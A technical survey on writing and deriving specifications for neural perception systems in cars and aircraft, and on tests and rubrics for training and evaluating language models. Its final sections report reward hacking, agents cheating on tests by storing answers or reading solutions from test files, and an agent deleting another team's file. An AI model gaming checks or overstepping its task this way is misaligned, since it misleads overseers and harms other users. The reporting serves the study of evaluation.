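The rules in a rulebook govern what the car does, so engineers can write them without defining a pedestrian in pixels. In 2018, Seshia and colleagues proposed the same approach for perception networks. Engineers first write a requirement on the whole system, called a system-level specification, and then derive from it what the network must do. Seshia and colleagues consider the first step feasible "at least for engineered systems". For the brake, that step produces the distance rule.

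Placing the requirement on the whole system changes the question from whether the network labels every image correctly to whether the car keeps its distance. The two questions can have different answers. A network may miss a pedestrian 200 metres away without causing danger, and a car with a perfect network may still crash if its brakes are weak. A proof of the distance rule therefore shows only that the network's mistakes never bring the car too close under the modelled conditions, not that the network recognises pedestrians.

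Placing the requirement on the whole system also moves the difficulty with pixels from the property Φ to the environment model E. The rule is about distances but the network receives images, so a proof needs E to describe which images the camera produces in which situations.

Engineers still want a requirement on the network itself, because they usually have to verify a large system one part at a time. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that the controller keeps the car safe as long as the network behaves in a certain way, and prove separately that it does. Researchers have found several ways to derive this requirement on the network, with guarantees of different strength.

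### Searching only where a mistake can matter

In compositional falsification, Dreossi and colleagues use the system's rule to decide which images are worth testing:

1. Simulate the car with an imaginary network that is always right, for many combinations of speed and distance. If the car still violates the rule, no network can prevent it.
2. Simulate the same combinations with a network that is always wrong. If the car still satisfies the rule, the camera probably doesn't matter there.
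3. Keep the combinations that are safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2. These form the "region of uncertainty".
4. Generate images of situations in this region and look for ones that the real network gets wrong.
5. Simulate the whole system in those situations and check whether it violates the rule.

The first three steps need no images, so they cover two numbers instead of 1.8 million colour values.

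In the main experiment, a car approaches a stationary car at up to 40 mph from up to 60 metres away and must not hit it. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and the braking system uses the camera only for obstacles farther away. Dreossi and colleagues made the images from pictures of a desert road, varying the brightness, the other car's distance and its position across the road. They tested 1,000 combinations and found that the image classifier AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. They then simulated situations in which it missed the car:

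| Initial speed | Initial distance | Satisfaction degree | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | yes |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | yes |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | yes |
| 24 mph | 35 m | +7.40 | no |
| 25 mph | 45 m | +7.67 | no |
| 28 mph | 50 m | +9.93 | no |

The degree is the smallest distance in metres between the cars, and it is negative if the simulated car drives through the obstacle. To check that the missed detections caused the collisions, the researchers moved the other car sideways in the picture, to a position where AlexNet should recognise it. The degree for 27 mph and 45 metres rose from −23.86 to +9.09.

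The collisions also depend on the simulated brakes. Hard braking stops a real car from 25 mph in about 8 metres, and the radar covers the last 30 metres, so missing an obstacle at 40 metres should not cause a collision. It does in the simulation, which suggests a fault in the simulated controller as well as in the network.

In another simulation, a network used to detect cows labelled 95 per cent of the validation images correctly, but the car hit the cow for most of the misclassified images that the search found.

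Seshia and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that constraints derived in this way are "a guidance on where to search for counterexamples" rather than a specification of the network. The region of uncertainty does not determine which mistakes are acceptable, and three of the six missed detections in the table did no harm.

A network that is sometimes wrong can also be worse than one that is always wrong. In Badithela and colleagues' example of a car approaching a pavement, the controller slows down for any object, so a network that always mistakes a pedestrian for another object slows the car more reliably than one that sometimes reports an empty pavement. If the worst behaviour is a mixture of right and wrong answers, step 2 can overlook dangerous situations.

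### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits how far the network's estimate may be from the truth. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives two conditions for such a contract. The permitted range must contain the network's actual estimates in at least some of the possible environments, and the system must stay safe for every estimate in the range.

Suppose the brake's controller commands braking when the estimated distance to a pedestrian falls to 26 metres. As in the earlier example, the car takes half a second to react, then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and must stay more than 5 metres from the pedestrian.

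| Speed | True distance at which the car must react | Permitted overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | more than 16.25 m | less than 9.75 m |
| 14 m/s | more than 24.25 m | less than 1.75 m |
| 16 m/s | more than 29 m | none; even a perfect estimate is too late |

The requirement on the network is now a number in metres that depends on the speed. It limits only overestimates, because the distance rule doesn't forbid braking too early. A requirement to reach the destination would add a limit on underestimates.

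Engineers can prove from the physics of the car that these limits are sufficient, without using any images, but they have to test whether the network stays within them. Researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and used them to prove that a car doesn't leave its lane. Such a proof doesn't hold if the network's errors on the road are larger than the contract allows. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) studies such contracts for automated landing.

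While driving, the car has only an estimate of the true distance. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore learns a function that maps each estimate to its possible error. If the estimate is 30 metres and the error may be 4, a cautious controller acts as if the distance were 26. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also uses contracts to work out how uncertain the true state is.

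Some analyses use an error bound that an engineer chose by hand. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that a hand-chosen bound makes a formal guarantee impossible. It uses conformal prediction to derive the bounds from data and lets them vary with the system's state, so that large errors in one situation need not loosen the bound everywhere.

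The guarantee is probabilistic, so it weakens over a long run unless the bound covers the whole run or is much stricter at each step.

### Working backwards from the edge of the taxiway

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact condition on Boeing's TaxiNet, a network that uses images of a taxiway to estimate how far a plane is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

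In the simplest version, position and heading each have three ranges (left, centre and right), so there are nine possible estimates. A program starts from the forbidden states, works backwards, and rules out every estimate that would make the controller steer the plane into one of them. The result is the "weakest assumption". The system satisfies both rules if and only if the network's outputs satisfy this assumption.

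From the assumption, a second program extracts requirements for single images. Suppose the plane is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the line and pointing more than 11.66 degrees to the right, so it must turn left. The network may then return any of three estimates:

- right of the line, pointing right (the correct estimate)
- near the line, pointing right
- right of the line, pointing roughly straight ahead

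The last two are wrong, but the controller turns left in all three cases. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner uses such requirements to help work out what the network has to do.

The assumption stays small as the ranges become finer. It has 7 states with nine possible estimates and 301 states with 303, and a laptop computed the larger version in 82 seconds. But Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network satisfies the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the light precisely. They instead use the assumption as a monitor that checks the network's outputs while the plane is moving.

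A monitor can't observe the plane's true position, so it needs a version of the assumption that refers only to estimates. This version is stricter and may forbid harmless outputs. It works for TaxiNet even if the estimates are arbitrarily wrong, because in the model the plane starts at a known position and moves exactly as commanded. The monitor can therefore calculate the position from the commands alone. A gust of wind or a slippery surface would invalidate this guarantee. The system also needs a safe response to a forbidden estimate, such as stopping the plane.

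### From a formula to an error rate

Badithela and colleagues went from the network to the system in 2021, using its confusion matrix to compute the probability that a car satisfies a temporal logic formula. In one case, the car starts at its top speed and needs ten steps to stop for a pedestrian. In the first nine steps the network must report "pedestrian" or "object", since both make the car slow down, and in the last it must report "pedestrian". With probabilities of 12/15 and 10/15, this gives

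(12/15)⁹ · (10/15) ≈ 0.09

The paper prints 0.895, which must be a misplaced decimal point.

The same formula can provide a requirement on the network. If the network must report "pedestrian" correctly all ten times with a probability of at least 99 per cent, its rate r must satisfy r¹⁰ ≥ 0.99, so r must be at least 99.9 per cent. Badithela and colleagues left the general form of this reverse calculation to future work. *Pacti* (2023), a software tool for calculating with contracts, derives such bounds on the confusion matrix from the required probability. Developers can then compare the detector's test-set results with the bounds, without simulating the car.

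Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, applied the method to YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018, using recordings of real traffic. Even at the lowest top speed, the probability of satisfying the requirement was only about 20 per cent. The detector found 31 of the 152 pedestrians within 10 metres. It used a single camera and had been trained on a different dataset, so a current system with several sensors should do much better. In a separate test with randomly generated confusion matrices, the probability approached 1 when the detector found more than 99 per cent of pedestrians.

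They also changed what the matrix counts. A car that stops for a group of pedestrians doesn't need to detect every member, so one of their matrices records only whether the detector found any pedestrian in the group. Another version uses a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance, which roughly doubled the computed probability at low speeds. The requirement on the car therefore helps determine how to measure the network.

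All these rates are estimates from a limited number of images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore computes confidence intervals in a study of the taxiing plane. More images narrow the intervals but don't correct for conditions missing from the data.

### Errors that persist from image to image

The calculations by Badithela and colleagues assume independent errors, but real errors often persist from one image to the next. Suppose a network detects a pedestrian in 90 per cent of images and the car takes ten images on its approach:

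| What the car needs | Failures if errors are independent | Failures if all ten images have the same result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one detection | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |
| Ten detections | 65% | 10% |

Assuming that errors are independent can make a system look far safer than it is, or less safe, depending on how the controller uses the detections. A requirement on the error rate alone is therefore incomplete. Engineers would also need to limit how long errors may last, or test the network on whole approaches instead of single images.

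Lighting is one cause of persistent errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, and analyses the system by scenario. An average can hide such a difference. If a network misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 20 per cent at night, and a tenth of the images were taken at night, its overall miss rate is 2.9 per cent, which is too high for the day and far too low for the night.

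### Similar scenes instead of similar pixels

A pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes thousands of pixels, so pixel-level perturbation robustness says little about whether the network will still detect them. Seshia and colleagues proposed semantic perturbation robustness, which compares scenes instead. A scene s is a list of features, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians and the shape of the road. A renderer R turns it into an image, and the requirement is

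for all scenes s, s′: s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

The sign ≈ means "similar", and an engineer has to define it for both scenes and outputs.

The desert-road experiment used a very simple version of this idea, with three numbers per scene. The search found an isolated picture in which a second classifier, Inception-v3, missed the car, among many that it labelled correctly. This is a counterexample to semantic perturbation robustness if a nearby, correctly labelled picture counts as similar. The error was harmless for the braking system because the car was 4.88 metres away, a distance the radar handles.

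The requirement shares two weaknesses with the pixel version. It compares the network only with itself, and the chain argument applies if "similar output" means "same label". But the scene description records whether a pedestrian is present, so engineers can require the correct label for every rendered scene. They also have far fewer numbers to search than with pixels. The result covers only the features in the description, and three numbers for position, distance and brightness leave out rain, unusual clothing and pedestrians half hidden by a van.

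### What the derivation takes for granted

A derived requirement is correct only for the environment model it came from. At 14 metres per second, the contract in the example permits an overestimate of almost 1.75 metres, but it assumes the pedestrian stands still. The car takes 2.25 seconds to react and stop. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers about 3.4 metres in that time, so the car comes within 3.4 metres even if the distance estimate is perfect. The controller would have to react earlier, and all the limits on the network would change. A wet road has the same effect because the car brakes more slowly.

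If the model allows other people to move in every possible way, there is often no safe controller, so engineers have to decide which behaviour to assume, which the distance rule doesn't determine.

Results that use generated images also depend on the renderer. In the desert-road experiment, the researchers matched positions in the picture to distances by hand, with 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 standing for 40 metres. If a real car at 40 metres looks larger or smaller than the one pictured at 0.2, the test result applies to a different distance. The 2026 proofs for small braking systems, in which a generative network replaces the camera, have the same limitation. Engineers can test derived requirements on real photographs with measured distances, but those tests cover only the situations that someone has photographed.

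### Systems with no larger system around them

The approach works for the brake because the network is one part of a machine whose purpose is easy to state. Seshia and colleagues also describe networks in other roles. A network that decides on loan applications is the whole system, so there is no outer requirement from which to derive a correct decision. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands still has an outer requirement, the distance rule, but it produces no separate distance estimate for a perception contract to limit.

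A chatbot is a harder case, because the surrounding system consists of the people who read its answers. Engineers have equations for how a car brakes but not for how readers act on advice, and they have no goal for this system as definite as "stay 5 metres away".

The approach is usable again when the language model controls something with a clear boundary. If a chatbot fills in orders for a machine that dispenses medicine, engineers can require that the machine never release more than the maximum dose. They can check each order against that limit without specifying what the chatbot may say.

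## Can a specification be learned from data or from the network itself?

When no outer system supplies a requirement, as with loan decisions, developers still have examples labelled with the right answers. In machine learning, this labelled data usually serves as the specification, but it fixes the answer for only finitely many inputs. A program that stores the label of every training image and answers "no pedestrian" for all other images would match its training data perfectly. Developers guard against this by testing on images they kept out of training, but there are only finitely many of those too.

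Verification extends each label to a small neighbourhood around its input, as in local perturbation robustness. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls this "data as specification" and shows how little it covers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The 2021 verification competition allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any two images of the same digit differ by clearly more than that. The neighbourhoods around the training images therefore contain no test images. Larger neighbourhoods don't help, because they soon include counterexamples. For example, the network labels one image an 8 even though it is within 0.2 of a training image of a 1.

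Biased data leave whole regions without a requirement. If a dataset has no pictures of pedestrians at night, a network that misses all of them still agrees with every label. Wrong labels are worse, because a proof around a mislabelled image guarantees the wrong label for nearby images too. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that looks like a 1 to people and produces the network's typical response to a 1. Labels can also contradict each other. If two images with different labels differ by less than 2β, their neighbourhoods of size β overlap, and no network can satisfy both requirements.

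### Rules read off a trained network

Specification mining infers a specification from data, traces or a trained network. It began with ordinary software, where tools such as Daikon watch a program run and list the conditions that held every time. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to neural networks with a method now called Prophecy. Its inputs are a trained network, a dataset and a property of the output, such as "the label is 5". The method then:

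1. runs the network on every example and records which neurons in one layer are on (above zero) and which are off
2. trains a decision tree to predict from this record whether the output property holds
3. turns each branch of the tree that made no mistakes on the data into a rule, "if these neurons are on and those are off, the property holds"
4. asks a verifier to prove the rules that cover the most examples

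In the paper's small example, a network has two inputs, and its first two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂). In the sample data, the network chooses class 1 whenever the first neuron is on and the second is off. The proposed rule is that it does so for every input that produces this pattern, which means every input where x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. In that region the second neuron outputs 0, and the network gives class 1 the score 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and class 2 the negative of that score. Class 1's score is positive because x₁ > x₂, so the rule holds for every input in the region, not only the samples.

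Geng and colleagues use a simpler procedure without a tree. For each digit, they find the share of its training images that turn each neuron on. The pattern requires the neuron to be on if this share is at least δ and off if it is at most 1 − δ. Otherwise, the neuron may be either. Lowering δ constrains more neurons, so fewer images fit the pattern. With δ = 1, the pattern for the digit 1 fits 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 and eight images of other digits. With δ = 0.99, it fits 959 images of a 1 and none of other digits, and with δ = 0.9, it fits only 126 images of a 1.

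The share of inputs covered is not always given for the same rule that the verifier proved. The table includes two rules from *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), which describes the current version of the tool.

| Rule | Coverage | What the verifier proved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, "clear of conflict" (2019) | 28% of 384,221 inputs | a narrower version of the rule |
| Digit 1, activation pattern with δ = 0.99 (2022) | 84% of test images of a 1 | the rule, for all possible inputs |
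| Digit 5, Prophecy (2025) | 78% of test images | the rule, within the range of values in the images that support it |
| Digit 2, Prophecy (2025) | 18% of test images | that six of the nine other digits can't win; it ran out of time on the other three |

For ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, the verifier succeeded only after the researchers fixed the state of more neurons. In one proof that used the rule, they constrained 48 of the 50 neurons in a layer. They also proved 3,600 rules about the aircraft's position and speed directly, but these came from only 5,532 inputs, so a typical rule accounts for only one or two inputs.

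The proof for the digit 5 took 15 seconds, but it adds little to what the rule already states. The rule refers to a layer with ten neurons, apparently the network's scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the scores for eight of the other digits to be lower than that. The rule itself therefore puts 5 ahead of those eight, and the verifier only has to prove that 5 also scores higher than 9. The activation pattern for the digit 1 is stronger evidence, because its proof covers the whole input space. Geng and colleagues also proved that no image can fit the patterns of two different digits at δ = 0.99. However, the digit 1 has the best coverage, and over all ten digits the patterns fit 78 per cent of the test images.

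Results are weaker on harder images. For CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues took seven photographs with known counterexamples nearby and required the network to resist only changes that keep the image within the pattern. With δ = 0.9 and changes ten times as large as in the competition, they could rule out one particular wrong label for three of the seven photographs. The known counterexamples still exist, but the new requirement doesn't apply to them.

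Prophecy's rules for CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, were no better than guessing. Gopinath and colleagues used them to predict from CLIP's neurons whether it would correctly tell cars from trucks. CLIP was right on 67 per cent of the test images that fitted the rule for correct answers. But the reported figures imply that it was right on 100 of the 149 images in the whole test set, which is also 67 per cent.

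All these rules refer to the neurons of one particular network, so retraining it can make them meaningless. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) avoids this by mining rules from reference algorithms that do the same job as the network, for tasks such as choosing the bit rate of a video stream. These rules can apply to other networks, and experts can check them against what they know of the task. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates specifications directly from data, because writing them by hand is laborious and prone to error. Neither method can be applied unchanged to the pedestrian detector, since it has no reference algorithm and its data consist of pixels.

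### Formulas inferred from traces and questions

Mining can also produce temporal formulas from a set of traces, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The formula must agree with all the labels, and usually many formulas do. Suppose an engineer has labelled three short runs of a car, and two candidates remain: "brake until stopped", written *braking* U *stopped*, and "eventually stop", written F *stopped*.

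| Trace | Label | *braking* U *stopped* | F *stopped* |
|---|---|---|---|
| braking, braking, stopped | acceptable | true | true |
| stopped | acceptable | true | true |
| braking, braking, braking | unacceptable | false | false |
| coasting, stopped | not yet labelled | false | true |

The first three traces can't distinguish between the candidates, and a thousand more like them couldn't either. The fourth can, because the car coasts before it stops. If the engineer accepts that behavior, "brake until stopped" is wrong, and if not, "eventually stop" is too weak.

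Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate this kind of question. Their program lists every formula up to a certain length that agrees with the first few labels, and takes one of the shortest as its hypothesis. It then picks a rival, computes a trace on which the two disagree, and asks the user to label that trace. Each answer removes the formulas that conflict with it. The program stops when no trace distinguishes the hypothesis from any remaining rival. Earlier methods often required the user to judge a whole formula and construct a counterexample, which takes training in logic.

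One example is a delivery robot that must follow every pickup with a delivery, with no other pickup in between. When asked about the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", the user rejects it, which eliminates the formula that requires only a later delivery. The program finds the right formula after 16 labelled traces and one hint in plain language, compared with 20 traces without the hint.

The program found all 36 target formulas in every run when it compared the hypothesis with all rivals. When any sequence of events was allowed, it needed an average of 16.2 labelled traces, including ten random ones at the start. This is a small number for up to 5.1 million candidates. If every answer removed half of them, about 22 answers would be enough, and the longest targets took 21 on average.

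Stopping early was much less reliable. When the program compared only three rival formulas at a time, it found the right one in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in simulated environments, depending on the order of the rivals. Random testing rarely exposed the wrong formulas, because they differed from the right ones only in rare situations. Testing with 60 random runs of the environment caught three of 135 failures, and testing with 300 caught 21.

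The user in these experiments was a program that always answered correctly. The learner deletes every formula that disagrees with an answer, so a single mistake by a human user would permanently delete the right formula. Using incorrect hints to exclude candidates similarly reduced the success rate to between 54 and 74 per cent. Roy and Huang also assumed that the length of the target formula was known to within one symbol. Allowing one more symbol in a test with a long target raised the number of candidates to 31.4 million.

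For a perception system, the more serious limit is that the learner can only build formulas from events it is given, such as "pickup" and "deliver". It could learn that a car must brake until the pedestrian has left the road, but only if something else already detects when a pedestrian is on the road.

### Another model as the specification

A second network can supply the missing vocabulary. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network f that drives a car and must slow down at stop signs. They train another network g only to recognise stop signs and require:

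for every image x: g(x) = "yes" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate"

They call g a specification network. The verifier treats the two networks as one larger network and searches for an image on which they violate the rule. In the experiments, f was a small classifier that had to name the sign or digit whenever g recognised it. For 16 × 16 pixel images of traffic signs, the verifier proved that every network tested obeyed this rule. For handwritten digits, it found counterexamples in all but one case, where it ran out of time.

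The traffic-sign result is surprising because the requirement also covers images of random noise, on which two separately trained networks seldom agree. Xie and colleagues suspect that the images' low resolution explains the result. A specification network that never answers "yes" would also make the rule true, so such a proof means little without evidence that g recognises signs. Because global requirements cover noise, many of their counterexamples look like nothing a camera would record. A specification network can exclude them. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce familiar images, and applied the requirement only to images it reproduced well. The resulting counterexamples looked much more like digits.

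In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that turns camera images into the next point for a car to steer towards. One requirement was that it never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. People labelled images by whether they showed such a bend, and the researchers used the labels to train a small classifier, the "input property characteriser", to detect it. The classifier takes as input the values of neurons close to the Audi network's output instead of the image, so the verifier has to analyse only the last few layers.

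The verifier proved this requirement assuming that the neurons stay within the range of values seen in the training data, which came from one stretch of German motorway. It could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend. For other properties, the method failed before verification. A classifier for "there is traffic in the next lane" was barely better than chance, probably because the network discards information irrelevant to steering.

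The characteriser can also make mistakes. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses it, Cheng and colleagues' guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's output is safe on all the training images the characteriser misses. This number can mislead because γ is a share of all images, not just those with bends. If 10 per cent of images show a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses 5 per cent of those, γ is 0.5 per cent and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5 per cent, but the proof doesn't cover the bends it misses.

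In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) take their vocabulary from CLIP instead of training a classifier for each property. They map between CLIP's internal representation and that of an image classifier, which lets them write and check requirements in terms of named concepts. Each concept therefore has whatever meaning CLIP has learned for it.

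A simulator needs no classifier, because it knows what it has drawn. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, propose including the simulator in the formula. If g now stands for the simulator, which turns a scene description s into an image, the requirement is

for every scene s: Φ(s, f(g(s)))

The property Φ can mention pedestrians because s lists them. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also suggest splitting f into two parts, one that recovers the relevant facts of the scene from the image to within a small error and one that decides how to drive. Engineers could then verify the perception part once and check the driving part separately for each country's traffic rules.

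Their tiny experiment uses a simulator that draws white dots on a black square, and the network must call for a change of direction if a dot lies in the lower half. The solver Z3 proved that the network never misses such a dot, in 0.04 seconds for 3 × 3 pixels, 30 seconds for 5 × 5 and 434 seconds for 7 × 7. The three other solvers failed at 7 × 7. The simulator can draw only 19,650 images of that size, few enough to test one by one. A realistic simulator would have thousands or millions of parameters, and someone would have to translate its drawing procedure into logic. Even then, the proof would apply only to generated images, not to real streets.

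### Does a mined rule describe what should happen?

The main objection to mining is that a rule taken from a system's behaviour describes what the system does, not what it should do. Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern for the digit 1 could, to some extent, serve as a machine-checkable definition of that digit in MNIST, but it defines what one network treats as a 1. In their 2019 experiments, Gopinath and colleagues used their usual method to extract a rule from an image of a 1 that the network had labelled 2. The rule described a whole region of images that the network mislabels in the same way. Such a rule is useful for finding the cause of an error, but using it as a specification would require the network to make that error.

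Whether the objection applies to formulas learned from traces depends on where the labels come from. A user who rejects the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" is stating what should happen. If engineers mark every recorded run as acceptable, the learned formula describes what usually happens. For example, a speed limit mined from recordings of motorway traffic would probably be above the legal one. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) therefore checks separately whether a candidate assertion holds in the program's runs and whether it matches what the user meant. It notes that earlier mining methods did not evaluate both.

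A network used as a specification must itself be specified. Xie and colleagues recommend training it on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks don't make the same mistakes. Suppose the network being checked, f, misses 1 per cent of stop signs, and the specification network, g, recognises 99 per cent. If their errors are independent, g recognises nearly all the signs that f misses, and each of these is a counterexample. If both miss the same signs, the verifier may prove the rule even though f misses 1 per cent. Xie and colleagues did not measure how independent the errors were. Cheng and colleagues' characteriser is even less independent, since it reads the neurons of the network it is meant to check. If that network's early layers take a bend for a straight road, the characteriser will probably miss the bend too, and the requirement won't apply.

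The regress ends when engineers estimate g's miss rate on real photographs. A proof of the stop-sign rule shows that f slows down for every sign that g recognises, so f's miss rate is at most g's. Engineers could estimate f's miss rate on the same photographs without a proof, but the proof also covers images that g recognises and nobody has photographed. It also allows g to be reused. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing bodies could publish reference networks, which would concentrate the work of checking on a few models.

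Mined rules can also be useful without being requirements. In the ACAS Xu study, using a rule about one layer as an intermediate step in proving a human-written requirement reduced the time from 31 minutes to 7. Mined rules can also be used for run-time monitoring. Cheng and colleagues assume in their proof that neurons stay within the range seen in training, and a monitor can warn when one leaves it. Prophecy can label each new output as probably correct, probably incorrect or uncertain. Such monitors detect unfamiliar inputs better than wrong answers, so they may not warn when the network confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post. They can also warn too often. For example, a monitor based on the pattern for the digit 1 would flag 176 of the 1,135 test images that do show a 1.

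A person can also read a mined rule and decide whether to adopt it. Domain experts did this for ACAS Xu. Under one rule, the advice is "clear of conflict" whatever the two speeds are if the other aircraft is 48,608 feet away, directly behind, and heading in nearly the opposite direction. This makes sense because the aircraft are flying apart. The experts confirmed that the rule was valid and new to them. They could judge it because pilots understand every input quantity. A rule about which of 32 neurons are on when a network recognises a 2 is just as short, but nobody can tell by reading it whether it is right. Human review therefore works best for systems whose requirements people could have written themselves, although mining may find a requirement that nobody had thought of.

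## How are requirements written for language models and software agents?

Software is one area where people write requirements in advance. When a developer asks a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs programs on its own) to fix a bug, the project usually has unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. The tests form a Boolean specification, because the program either passes or fails. Proof checkers such as Lean also give Boolean verdicts, accepting a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic.

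No program can check whether medical advice is helpful, so developers use scores for such questions. The score may come from a preference model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It may also come from a model judge, a language model that grades the answer. A judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use the score

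Σ wⱼvⱼ / (sum of the positive weights)

where vⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. Negative weights penalise faults. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to see a doctor today, 3 for naming the likely causes and −4 for an unsafe dose. An answer that does all three scores (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.5, the same as a safe answer that earns 4 of the 8 points. As with other weighted sums, enough small merits can make up for a dangerous fault.

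*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a test result as a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. Both tests and rubrics can provide rewards for training. In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If every answer fails the tests, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt, but a rubric may still show which answer came closest. In evaluation, the same tests and rubrics produce a pass rate or an average score.

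### Checkable rewards and rubrics compared

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable by a program wherever possible. A program takes very little compute to run, gives the same verdict every time and isn't affected by flattery. The guide adds that such a reward is hard to game only when passing the check is the same as reaching the goal. Proof checking comes close to meeting this condition. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) argued that it could supply training feedback in advanced mathematics, where worked solutions are scarce.

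Comparing rubric rewards directly with checkable rewards requires tasks that allow both, such as coding. In preliminary experiments for *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), rubrics written by a relatively weak model could not match rewards from tests, though a stronger rubric model might do better. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining the two kinds of reward beat using either alone. That study used checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, so it shows that the two complement each other but doesn't show which is better.

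Where only rubrics are available, the judge need not be expensive. Plesner and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with different judges. Two inexpensive judges cut the estimated grading cost by about 99 per cent compared with frontier models, and the trained models scored on average 1 to 3 points lower than those trained with the best judge tested. The loss was larger in some settings, and one very weak judge left the smallest model worse than before training. The final scores also came from frontier models applying rubrics, so the experiment could not reveal faults in the rubrics.

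Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such faults, first by measuring the judge's errors. In medical training with a weak judge, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the judge's newly credited criteria at the start and 65 per cent by the end. With a strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A typical error by the weak judge was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

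Using stronger models as judges did not fix the rubric's flaws. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they compared overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and under 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this imbalance as only a plausible cause because they did not train with a rebalanced rubric. All their evaluators were also language models, so they may miss the same problems.

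### A program that passes its tests and is wrong

Tests are also a partial specification. The web framework Django has a format code that should print every year with four digits, so that year 1 becomes 0001. Suppose the tests check only that 999 gives "0999" and 2026 gives "2026", and an agent writes:

```
def format_year(year):
    if year < 1000:
        return "0" + str(year)
    return str(year)
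```

This function passes both tests but turns year 1 into "01". A third test for year 1 would expose the error, but a program that only stores the three expected answers would pass too. The sentence "print every year with four digits" covers every year from 1 to 9999. A developer could test all 9,999 of these inputs, but most programs have far too many inputs to test.

The faulty function could be an honest mistake. Storing the expected answers would be reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

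### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives cheating rates for 20 models. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates at the high end of the range: 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

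The estimates are too uncertain to rank models with similar rates reliably. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 per cent, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the difference between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than gaming tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

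Cheating can also distort evaluations. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from the test system's files. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its automatic counts of such behaviour as lower bounds because the language model that reviews the runs may miss some cases.

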